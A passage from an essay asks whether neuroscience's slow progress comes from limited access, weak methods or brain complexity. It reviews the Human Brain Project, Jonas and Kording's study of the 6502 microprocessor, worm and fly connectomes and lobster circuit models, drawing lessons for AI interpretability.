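A mediation committee of 27 scientists then examined the dispute, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that several board members' projects benefited from its decisions. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and shifted towards building shared tools and data services, which became a platform called EBRAINS.

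When the Human Brain Project closed in September 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. It had produced thousands of papers and a detailed three-dimensional atlas covering about 200 brain regions, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had identified before. Its researchers had also mapped about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. A clinical trial had recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether computer models of their brains could help surgeons find where seizures start.

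People judge these results very differently, partly because they have different aims in mind. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the European Commission, call the results impressive. They take the project's specific objective to have been a digital infrastructure for brain research, which EBRAINS is. They are more cautious about the ultimate aim they quote from the original proposal, "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", and write that attempts to connect the brain's smallest parts to behaviour are still at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

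### Complexity or bad management

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park attributes the failure to a property of the brain itself, computational irreducibility. Nobody can predict what a computationally irreducible system will do except by letting it run through every step. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following each day in between. Park argues that no such shortcut exists for an ecosystem, or for a brain interacting with its surroundings, and that this set a hard limit on what the Human Brain Project could achieve. He expects the same limit to apply to very capable AI systems.

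Irreducibility fits this history poorly. If brains are irreducible, the only way to predict them is to simulate them step by step, as Markram proposed to do. Irreducibility might explain why a finished simulation would teach people little, but not why nobody finished one. Park also quotes a critic of the project, Peter Dayan, who called the plan to build a larger simulation "radically premature". An attempt can be premature because the necessary data don't exist yet, even if the goal is achievable.

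The case for bad management is stronger. Besides the mediators' findings, Scientific American reported that a secret jury of 25 experts, with as few as one neuroscientist among them, had selected the project. Christoph Ebell, who became its executive director, described a feedback loop in which politicians, officials and scientists kept exaggerating its promises to justify the budget. The United States announced its BRAIN Initiative in the same year and met similar scepticism, but a panel of scientists spent a year defining the programme, and many teams then competed for grants to build better tools. By 2015 it was faring much better. Both programmes studied the brain, so the brain's complexity alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the American programme also had an easier task, since building tools doesn't require simulating a brain.

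Good management would probably not have saved the simulation either. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, points out that many of the tools for measuring the cellular details the simulation needed did not exist, and that the project never planned to collect those measurements. This is the access explanation applied to one case. Other critics doubted that a faithful copy of the brain would explain anything, just as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. A later model from the collaboration partly supports their view. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a simulation of 4.2 million detailed neurons in rat cortex. The journal's reviewers found its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

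The project failed for several reasons, and its failure is weak evidence about whether brains are too complex to understand. It is better evidence that funders and scientists can badly misjudge how close they are to understanding them.

### Predictions from 2014, checked in 2026

Mineault's August 2026 essay is a rare measure of the field's pace between two fixed dates. It returns to *The Future of the Brain*, a November 2014 book of essays that invited readers to check its claims a decade later. The Publishers Weekly review complained that nearly every essay looked ahead and concluded that "we know remarkably little" for now. The afterword, by Christof Koch and Gary Marcus, includes forecasts from an imaginary time traveller from 2064.

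| Expectation | Outcome, according to Mineault |
|---|---|
| The Allen Institute in Seattle will catalogue the brain's cell types, their connections and their responses to sights | Delivered, with the data free online |
| The Human Brain Project will simulate rodent and human brains | Modest advances; after 2015 it turned partly to data infrastructure |
| Inaccurate simulations will cost brain research public support in the 2020s | The backlash against the project came much earlier, and Markram lost the leadership in 2015 |

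Mineault concludes that detailed plans backed by a budget and an organisation can usually meet their goals, and that tool-builders often achieved the capability they wanted even when their proposed method failed. Turning discoveries into treatments is still hard. The tools for analysing data are much like those of 2014, with one clear exception.

This is one researcher's assessment of a book that leaned towards large data-gathering projects and included chapters by their planners. Completing an atlas is also easier to verify than understanding the cortex. Even so, the contrast between abundant new data and familiar analyses is roughly what the methods explanation predicts. A longer history, *Sciences of the brain* (2015), likewise finds that neuroscience has advanced more through technology than through concepts. The BRAIN Initiative's supporters describe a similar mixture. *BRAIN @ 10* (2024)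 reports "remarkable success" in speeding up research on neural circuits, while *Inventing the Future of Neuroscience*, from NINDS, one of the American institutes behind the initiative, acknowledges that much about the brain remains unknown.

### Slow compared with what

Some scientists would object that neuroscience has moved at a normal rate and only looks slow beside AI. Forty-six years passed between Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and the first detailed structure of a potassium channel, and about twenty between the theory of the heading ring and its discovery in flies. Other sciences have had gaps as long or longer. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists learned the structure of DNA in 1953. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s.

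Comparing neuroscience with AI is also misleading, because AI's rapid progress has been in building systems rather than explaining them. Engineers didn't need an explanation of the brain to build these systems. Renato Duarte argues in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience in their machinery and operating principles. The fair comparison is with interpretability, which is a much younger field.

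Dissatisfaction with the field may also depend on whether people have in mind scientists' collective understanding or an individual's. Tal Yarkoni's *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* argues that scientists already know quite a lot about the brain. Yarkoni expects their collective knowledge to grow by orders of magnitude, but doubts that any individual neuroscientist's understanding will keep up, since future scientists will be no cleverer than today's. If so, neuroscientists could keep making discoveries for a century and still say that they don't understand the brain.

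The objection is a good one, but it doesn't refute the first premise, which is only that understanding is still partial after long work. It does weaken the inference from slow progress to some special obstacle in brains, because if sciences of complicated things normally take many decades, neuroscience's record needs no unusual explanation. The argument's stronger conclusion therefore loses support, but the weaker one, that understanding will come too late, does not. At the ordinary pace of a science, interpretability would need decades, while AI developers release new models every few months.

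## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. People know how the machines they design work, so a few scientists have asked what would happen if researchers studied a machine the way they study living things.

### A radio and a computer

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists trying to fix a transistor radio with about a hundred components. All they know is that the box should play music. They buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss silences the radio, traces it to a long extendable metal object, and names that object the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds a graphite object that some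 radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. Both objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands. The two camps argue until someone discovers the switch that determines which object the radio needs.

These biologists can mend a radio with one visibly burned-out part by copying that part from a working radio. They will probably fail if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't reveal its setting. Lazebnik blames the biologists' language. They draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and surround it with arrows, whereas engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and quantities. Such a diagram lets engineers recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do.

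Some of Lazebnik's colleagues thought cells were too complex for this approach. Lazebnik answered that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. He added that complexity depends partly on the observer, since the inside of a radio overwhelms a biologist but not an engineer.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about brain researchers who come across a computer. One attaches electrodes to its circuit board and finds more activity around the processor when there is a lot to calculate. Others photograph the heat it gives off and discover that opening a file involves the processor, memory, disk controller and disk together. By comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they learn to diagnose that fault. A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor and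 finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few with faulty video, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card.

Most of these findings are true and some are useful, but nobody on the team can explain how a computer works. Brown concluded that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms, like circuit theory in engineering, and that bench researchers need to understand it.

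A story can only show what its writer expects to happen. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran the experiment.

### The chip, as engineers understand it

Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that they did this because neuroscientists can't tell whether a new analysis is useful without the right data, or whether data are worth collecting without an analysis that works. With a chip, they have the data and already know how the system works.

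A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced 3,510 transistors and all their connections. A transistor is a switch that uses one electrical signal to control another. The map was accurate enough that a simulation of the chip built from it could run real games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes for each second of activity, and experimenters can change any of these states or voltages.

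Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick. They only started up and drew their opening pictures.

An engineer explains the chip at several levels. The top level is a cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts the instruction requires. For example, an instruction to add two numbers sends the contents of two registers (small stores that hold eight binary digits each) to the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The next instruction may save the result in memory.

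One level down, the arithmetic unit contains an adder built from one-bit adders. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits and produces a sum and a carry, so 1 + 1 gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which is the binary number 10. Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Each gate consists of a few transistors.

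Computer science undergraduates learn this account of how a microprocessor works, most of which does not refer to individual transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscience methods would at least lead towards it.

### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes. It sorts parts into types by what each part connects to and how far away those connections are. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had tried it on the area of the chip that holds three registers. One type it found consists of transistors that retain a digital value. Two others mostly act as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controls when the registers pass data to and from a bus, a set of wires that several parts share.

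In 2014 Jonas and Kording presented this sorting of the transistors as a success, because computer architects would recognise the types. In 2017 they called the same result superficially impressive. The chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting gave no idea of how the processor works. Both judgements are reasonable, because the algorithm found real patterns but a list of types doesn't explain a computation. The wiring diagram was still essential to the simulation, which also required knowing exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists don't know the equivalent for most neurons.

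Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left the switch permanently on. They counted a game as no longer working if the system failed to draw the first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 5.7% |
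| One game fails | 186 | 5.3% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The chip's designers included nothing specific to Donkey Kong, but a neuroscientist who found 186 parts whose failure stops only one game might announce the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas joked in an interview on the podcast Rationally Speaking, quoted in a 2017 post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, that such a part might give Mario his aggressive impulse to fight the ape. A part could seem specific to Donkey Kong if only that game happened to use a certain instruction before its first picture. A fault in the circuit for that instruction would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, but it would also stop any other program that needed the instruction.

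The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect are just as easy to misread. Many may be needed later in a game, after the test ends. And forcing a transistor on has no effect if it was already on whenever its state mattered.

### Recordings of the chip's activity

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate changes with some property of a stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel's cells, for example, are tuned to the angle of an edge. To look for tuning in the chip, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They then compared the transistors' spike rates with the brightness of the pixel Space Invaders had drawn most recently.

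A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak like those in textbooks. Yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording picked as examples directly helps set a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the program's work and the screen's appearance change with the stage of the game. Mistaking such tuning for a direct role would be much harder to catch in a brain, because nobody has its circuit diagram.

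The next analysis measured how transistors fire together. In a random sample of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how many fired at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in groups of neurons, and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact.

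Many transistors can fire together even when the correlation between any two is weak. Suppose that each of 64 transistors normally has a 10% chance of firing at any moment, but that in one moment out of every hundred, the chance rises to 50% for all of them. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.02. Half or more of them will fire together about once in 180 moments, whereas a model of independent transistors with the same average rate predicts this less than once in a hundred trillion moments. Any shared influence, including a clock signal, can produce this pattern, so it reveals little about what the transistors are computing.

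Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of thousands of cells in a region. Jonas and Kording imitated these recordings by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors. The averages looked much like brain signals, in that their power (signal strength at each frequency) fell with rising frequency roughly as it does in brains, and different regions had different rhythms. Some neuroscientists see the first property as a sign that the brain holds itself near a critical point between order and disorder, and the second as a clue to how regions communicate. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the calculation and explain almost nothing about it.

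Jonas and Kording then used these regional averages to ask which parts of the chip influence which others. Their method was Granger causality, which treats X as a possible cause of Y if the past of X helps to predict Y. It compares two forecasts:

Y now = (weighted past of Y) + error

Y now = (weighted past of Y) + (weighted past of X) + error

If the second forecast has clearly smaller errors, X "Granger-causes" Y. Despite the name, X can help to predict Y without affecting it, as a cock's crow predicts the sunrise.

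On the chip, the method was partly right. It correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. It also correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Without the circuit diagram, nobody could have told which of the reported influences were real. Even a fully accurate map of the influences between regions would not show what any region does.

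### Six dimensions and three known signals

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction describes many signals as mixtures of a few. Jonas and Kording used a version called non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activity as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

activity ≈ W × H

Here H contains a few patterns over time, and W gives how much each pattern contributes to each transistor's activity. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" uses six patterns, a number chosen by hand because it gave the most interpretable result, and compares each pattern with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose was already known.

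Some of the patterns matched real signals. One closely followed the processor's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. These two patterns correctly revealed that the 6502 uses a two-phase clock. A third tracked the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory.

These are real successes, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. The clock determines when transistors may switch, not what they calculate. Jonas and Kording also had a list of 25 meaningful signals to compare with the patterns. Neuroscientists have no such list of the brain's internal signals, though they can compare brain activity with things they measure outside the brain, such as a stimulus or a movement.

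### Is the chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. And a brain has no software separate from its hardware, whereas the same chip can run any number of programs.

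Jonas and Kording accept that people should be wary of generalising from processors to brains, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip behaves identically every time, has only a few thousand parts, and has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. The same reasoning applies to the point about spare circuits, because lesions are harder to interpret in a brain that compensates for damage.

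This reply doesn't address the separation of software from hardware. A game is a set of instructions in memory outside the processor, so studying the transistors alone could not reveal what Donkey Kong is about. A brain, by contrast, stores what it has learned in its own connections. The SelfAwarePatterns post argues that damage to a particular brain region very often takes away a particular ability, which would be surprising if the brain were a general-purpose computer. The post suggests that a fairer test would check how lesions affect the chip's own abilities, such as adding. A reader commented that if a computer were simulating a neural network, breaking one transistor could affect every simulated neuron, which would be more like removing a gene from every cell in a brain than like removing one neuron.

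This objection succeeds against the lesion experiment, because lesions probably reveal more about a brain than they did about the chip. Jonas and Kording would add that knowing where a function is located is only a first step towards understanding it. The objection is much weaker against the other analyses, because Granger causality and tuning curves gave misleading results about the chip's own circuits, whatever program the chip was running.

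The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) raises the possibility that the brain is not a computer. It cites an essay by the psychologist Robert Epstein, who denies that brains process information or store memories. If Epstein is right, the chip is a poor model of a brain, but neuroscientists would still be using methods that they had not checked against known answers.

### Whether the methods had a fair trial

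Critics also objected to how Jonas and Kording used the methods. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that the failure of one small group doesn't show that a whole field would fail after decades of building specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording applied a standard set of analyses to the processor as it ran three games. They did not then form a hypothesis from the first results and design an experiment to test it, as a working scientist would. They describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods.

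They also left out direct stimulation. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster sketches how it might have succeeded. Researchers could vary the voltages on one transistor and learn that it is a switch, then drive the inputs of a small group of transistors. If the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 gave outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the group would be a NAND gate. They could do the same with larger circuits, such as an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to work out how the circuits fit together.

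This plan is convincing for a chip, and Jonas and Kording could have tried it in their simulation, but it requires researchers to work out which parts belong together. The 6502 has more than six million possible pairs of transistors, and a researcher who drives two at random will rarely pick the inputs of the same gate. Engineers would group the transistors by recognising common gate designs in the wiring. Neuroscientists have no comparable catalogue of designs for the cortex, and Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules.

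Jonas and Kording admit that their choice of games is a weakness. Even a game's opening uses many parts of the processor at once, so an experimenter cannot see what each contributes. They could have run a program that only added numbers, but chose not to because neuroscientists can't load a custom program into an animal, and even simple laboratory tasks engage attention, perception and movement together.

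That defence is only partly right. Neuroscience's best results came from experiments that isolated one process. Hodgkin and Huxley held a nerve fibre's voltage constant so that they could measure its currents separately, and Hubel and Wiesel used single bars of light instead of natural scenes. The microprocessor study omitted this kind of experiment, so it left out much of what has made neuroscience succeed. It more closely matches its main target, projects that record as much activity as possible and hope to find the explanation in the data later. Jonas told Science News that the results should caution researchers against collecting large datasets without theories to guide them.

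### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording suggest three improvements. The first is to isolate one computation. The experimenters would have learned much more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor ran.

Better theory would also have helped. Researchers who know that processors contain adders can look for one and recognise it by its behaviour. The rule for adding binary digits is so specific that a circuit which obeys it for every input is almost certainly an adder. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that the study had all the data it needed but no prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Engineers working from the same wiring diagram would differ from neuroscientists mainly in knowing what to look for.

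The third suggestion is better data analysis, such as methods that search explicitly for a hierarchy or compare several processors. The standard methods treated 3,510 transistors as a flat list or grouped them by position, so they couldn't represent that transistors form gates and gates form adders. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* notes that the most complex computing systems have about as many transistors as a human brain has synapses, roughly 10¹⁵. Engineers can still modify these systems to get the features they want. So a huge number of parts doesn't by itself prevent understanding, at least when designers have arranged the parts in levels.

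*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the radio and the chip as reasons for neuroscience to define its goal more exactly, and gives a formal definition of "reverse engineering". The definition requires an explanation to preserve both a circuit's output and how the circuit computes it, since different circuits can compute the same function.

The idea of testing methods on known systems has also spread. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends it for tinnitus research and suggests that even trivial systems could be useful. In a well-known test from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found apparent brain activity when they didn't correct their statistics for the thousands of comparisons involved.

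### A second attempt on the same chip

Kording returned to the 6502 with a different aim, to find out whether a computer could learn to recognise cause and effect from recordings alone. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, first established the right answers by experiment. They changed the state of one transistor at a time, ran the simulation for half a clock cycle, and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run:

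effect of i on j = average of |state of j after changing i − state of j otherwise|

If the effect was above zero, they counted i as a cause of j. They repeated this for every transistor with a distinct pattern of activity, in 320 separate periods. Causes were rare, with only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs counted as causal in the first period.

The experiments also showed why the wiring diagram isn't enough. It doesn't record which of two connected transistors affects the other, and a connection may have no effect at a given moment. Changing transistor 134 at one moment affected no other transistor, although it was wired to several. Changing transistor 452, which acts on the clock circuit, affected a large part of the chip at one moment but very little at two earlier ones.

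Wang and Kording then trained a transformer on recordings from half of the chip as it ran Donkey Kong, along with labels for which pairs were causal. They tested it on the other half, in periods left out of training. They scored it by average precision, which is roughly the fraction of pairs it labels causal that really are causal, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score around 0.01 in the first period because so few pairs are causal.

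| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The transformer did far better than the standard methods, even on two games it hadn't been trained on. So the recordings contained a good deal of causal information that the standard methods had missed, which supports the methods explanation.

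But to train the transformer, Wang and Kording needed the right answers for half the chip, which they got by disturbing its transistors one by one. To apply the method to a brain, a neuroscientist would need comparable experiments on it or a simulation that closely resembles it. The output is still a list of which transistors affect which others. It doesn't identify gates or adders, so someone with only this list would have to do most of the work of explaining the chip. In 2026, *The Giant Hippocampus* still used the 6502 as its example of a system whose workings standard analyses fail to recover.

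### How far the result supports the methods explanation

Jonas and Kording had complete access to a chip that has a short description students learn, so their failure to explain it suggests that the methods were at fault, including the choice of experiments. How strongly this result applies to brains depends on how fair the test was. To show this, we can continue the earlier calculation from the probabilities based on neuroscience's slow progress alone, which were 0.32 for access, 0.32 for methods and 0.36 for complexity.

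In a fair test, the methods would probably succeed if the access explanation is right, so we can assume a 0.2 chance that they fail. We can assume a 0.9 chance under the methods explanation, and 0.5 under the complexity explanation, which has no clear implication for a simple chip. In a crude test, even good methods would probably fail, so the chances might be 0.7 under the access explanation, 0.9 under the methods explanation and 0.8 under the complexity explanation.

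| Explanation | Before the chip study | After failure in a fair test | After failure in a crude test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Methods | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Complexity | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The real study was probably closer to the crude test, because two researchers ran a standard set of analyses on three games as they started up and did no follow-up experiments. It therefore favours the methods explanation only modestly.

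Several analyses of the chip gave results that closely resemble findings about brains, and the usual interpretation of those results was wrong. Some transistors were tuned to brightness but had no direct role in it, and rhythms appeared that had no function. A neuroscientist who finds tuning or rhythms in a brain therefore needs further evidence before concluding that the brain uses them. This narrower conclusion is much more secure because it doesn't depend on whether the experiments could have explained the whole chip.

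Studying one chip can't show whether brains have a short description of how they work that better methods could find. The 6502 has one because its designers planned it in terms of adders and registers. Evolution didn't follow such a plan, and neither does the training of an artificial network. But an artificial network, like a brain, stores what it learns in its connections, so lesions may reveal more about it than they did about the chip. To test their own methods, AI researchers need artificial networks whose workings they already know.

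## Whether complete observation is enough

Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor in their chip, but standard methods didn't lead them to an explanation. The nearest equivalent in animals is a complete connectome, which biologists have for a small worm and for the brain of a fruit fly. The worm's connectome is forty years old, and nobody can yet explain most of what the worm does. Whether this is a second case in which full access failed depends on how much of the worm researchers could observe.

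### What full observability means

Researchers have full observability of an artificial network if they know five things:

1. the architecture: which units exist, how they connect, and what rule each unit applies to its inputs
2. the value of every weight
3. every activation on any input they choose
4. the learning rule that set the weights
5. the training data

The first two determine what the network does:

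output = f(input, weights)

Here f is the architecture. Anyone who has f and the weights can calculate the output for any input, and the activations are the intermediate results of that calculation, so the third item comes free with the first two. The learning rule and the data explain where the weights came from:

new weights = old weights + change(old weights, next batch of data)

Someone who also knows the starting weights and the order of the batches can repeat the whole training run, apart from small rounding differences.

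Neuroscientists don't have all five for any animal.

| | Artificial network (for its developers) | Worm | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Complete | Synapses mapped; most cells' response rules unknown | Synapses mapped in the brain; most cells' response rules unknown |
| Weights | Exact | Rough estimates from the size and number of synapses | Rough estimates from the number of synapses |
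| Activations | All, on any input | About half the neurons at once | Part of the brain at once |
| Learning rule | Known | Partly known | Partly known |
| Training data | Known | No record of the animal's life or ancestry | No record of the animal's life or ancestry |

The gap is clearest in the activations. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best results are about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Both come from calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each neuron glows more brightly when the cell is active. This usually gives 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to catch single spikes in many kinds of neuron. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of about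 60 moving animals, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 readings a second. For artificial networks, by comparison, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes using every unit's response to millions of inputs as ordinary practice.

### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks. It has 302 neurons, or 300 by some recent counts. The worm uses them to crawl, reverse, search for food, follow chemical and temperature gradients, sleep, and learn to approach smells it has encountered with food.

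In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The work took 15 years. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron-microscope images.

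Biologists have since used the map to work out several circuits that turn sensations into movements. But nobody can run it like a program, because a microscope image of a synapse doesn't reliably show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron C both directly and through neuron B. If every connection excites, activity in A raises activity in C by both routes. If B inhibits C, the routes oppose each other, and the effect on C depends on which is stronger. The same diagram is therefore compatible with C's activity rising, falling or staying the same.

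The map also doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs. Biologists think only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes, while others, including most motor neurons, seem to raise and lower their signals smoothly. White's team also had to combine sections from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male), so the map doesn't describe any one worm.

A wiring diagram also can't show where neuropeptides go, because these small signalling molecules don't need a synapse. They can drift away from the cell that releases them and act on any cell with a suitable receptor. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of neuropeptide and receptor.

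### Measured signals against the wiring

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They bred worms whose neurons contained a protein that activates the cell when light hits it, another that glows in the presence of calcium, and coloured labels that identify each neuron. They held a worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron for up to half a second, and recorded how the others responded. They repeated this with another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes.

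Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The true number is probably higher, since many of the other pairs passed neither this test nor the matching test for having no connection.

Because signals can travel between two cells by many routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network instead of comparing each response only with the synapses between those cells. They based the strengths of the connections on the synapses and their signs (exciting or inhibiting) on which genes each cell uses. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger real one. But overall, R², a measure of how well the predictions matched the real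 responses, was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average for every pair.

They then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding any connection that the map lacked. Agreement improved but stayed poor, so unknown strengths were probably only part of the problem.

Chemical signals called neuropeptides account for some of the rest. In mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release, neural activity matched the wiring somewhat better than in ordinary worms. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the simulation, would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these signals, which can act in less than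 a second.

The atlas also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm, although it wasn't built from that data. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the wiring-based simulation did a little better, and the measured signals did best.

The added genes made these worms sluggish, and they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. Some of the disagreement may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. But many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and that finding doesn't depend on the simulation.

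### Many settings, one rhythm

If a map lacks the strengths of the connections, researchers might hope to work them out from what the circuit does. A study of lobsters shows why this is hard. A small group of neurons in the lobster drives muscles of the stomach with a repeating rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, and used five, five and six versions of the three neurons:

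5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits

They ran every circuit and found that about 4 million, or 20%, fired in the right order. They then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range of the real animals. These circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

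Settings clearly matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed. But we can't tell from the rhythm alone which of the 452,516 successful settings a lobster has. Averaging over several animals can even produce settings that don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is about 100. One animal has strengths of 1 and 100, and another has 100 and 1. The averages are 50.5 and 50.5, whose product is about 2,550, so a circuit with those strengths would not work. Pooling data from different worms carries the same risk.

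A later study of the same model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested how well 100 different settings with similar output withstood changes. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own membranes. A connectome contains some information about synapses but almost none about membranes.

None of this prevents anyone from studying a single artificial network, because its weights can be read directly. But the lobster study suggests that this access may not be enough to explain even a very small network. Prinz and colleagues knew every number in their three-neuron circuits, and only 26 of those numbers differed from one circuit to another (19 properties of the neurons' membranes and the strengths of the seven synapses). The synapses readily explained the rhythm in some circuits, but in many others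 Prinz and colleagues found no immediately obvious explanation. They weren't trying to explain each circuit, and a closer look might have succeeded.

### Wiring plus a task in the fruit fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female fruit fly, which is far larger than the worm's. Where this map overlaps with an earlier one from another fly, the strong connections largely agree, so most of the map should hold for other flies. A region that flies need for learning about smells varies much more between flies.

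Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, asked whether wiring could predict activity if researchers also knew what a circuit was for. They chose the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and pieced together its wiring from earlier partial maps. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. For each connection they assumed:

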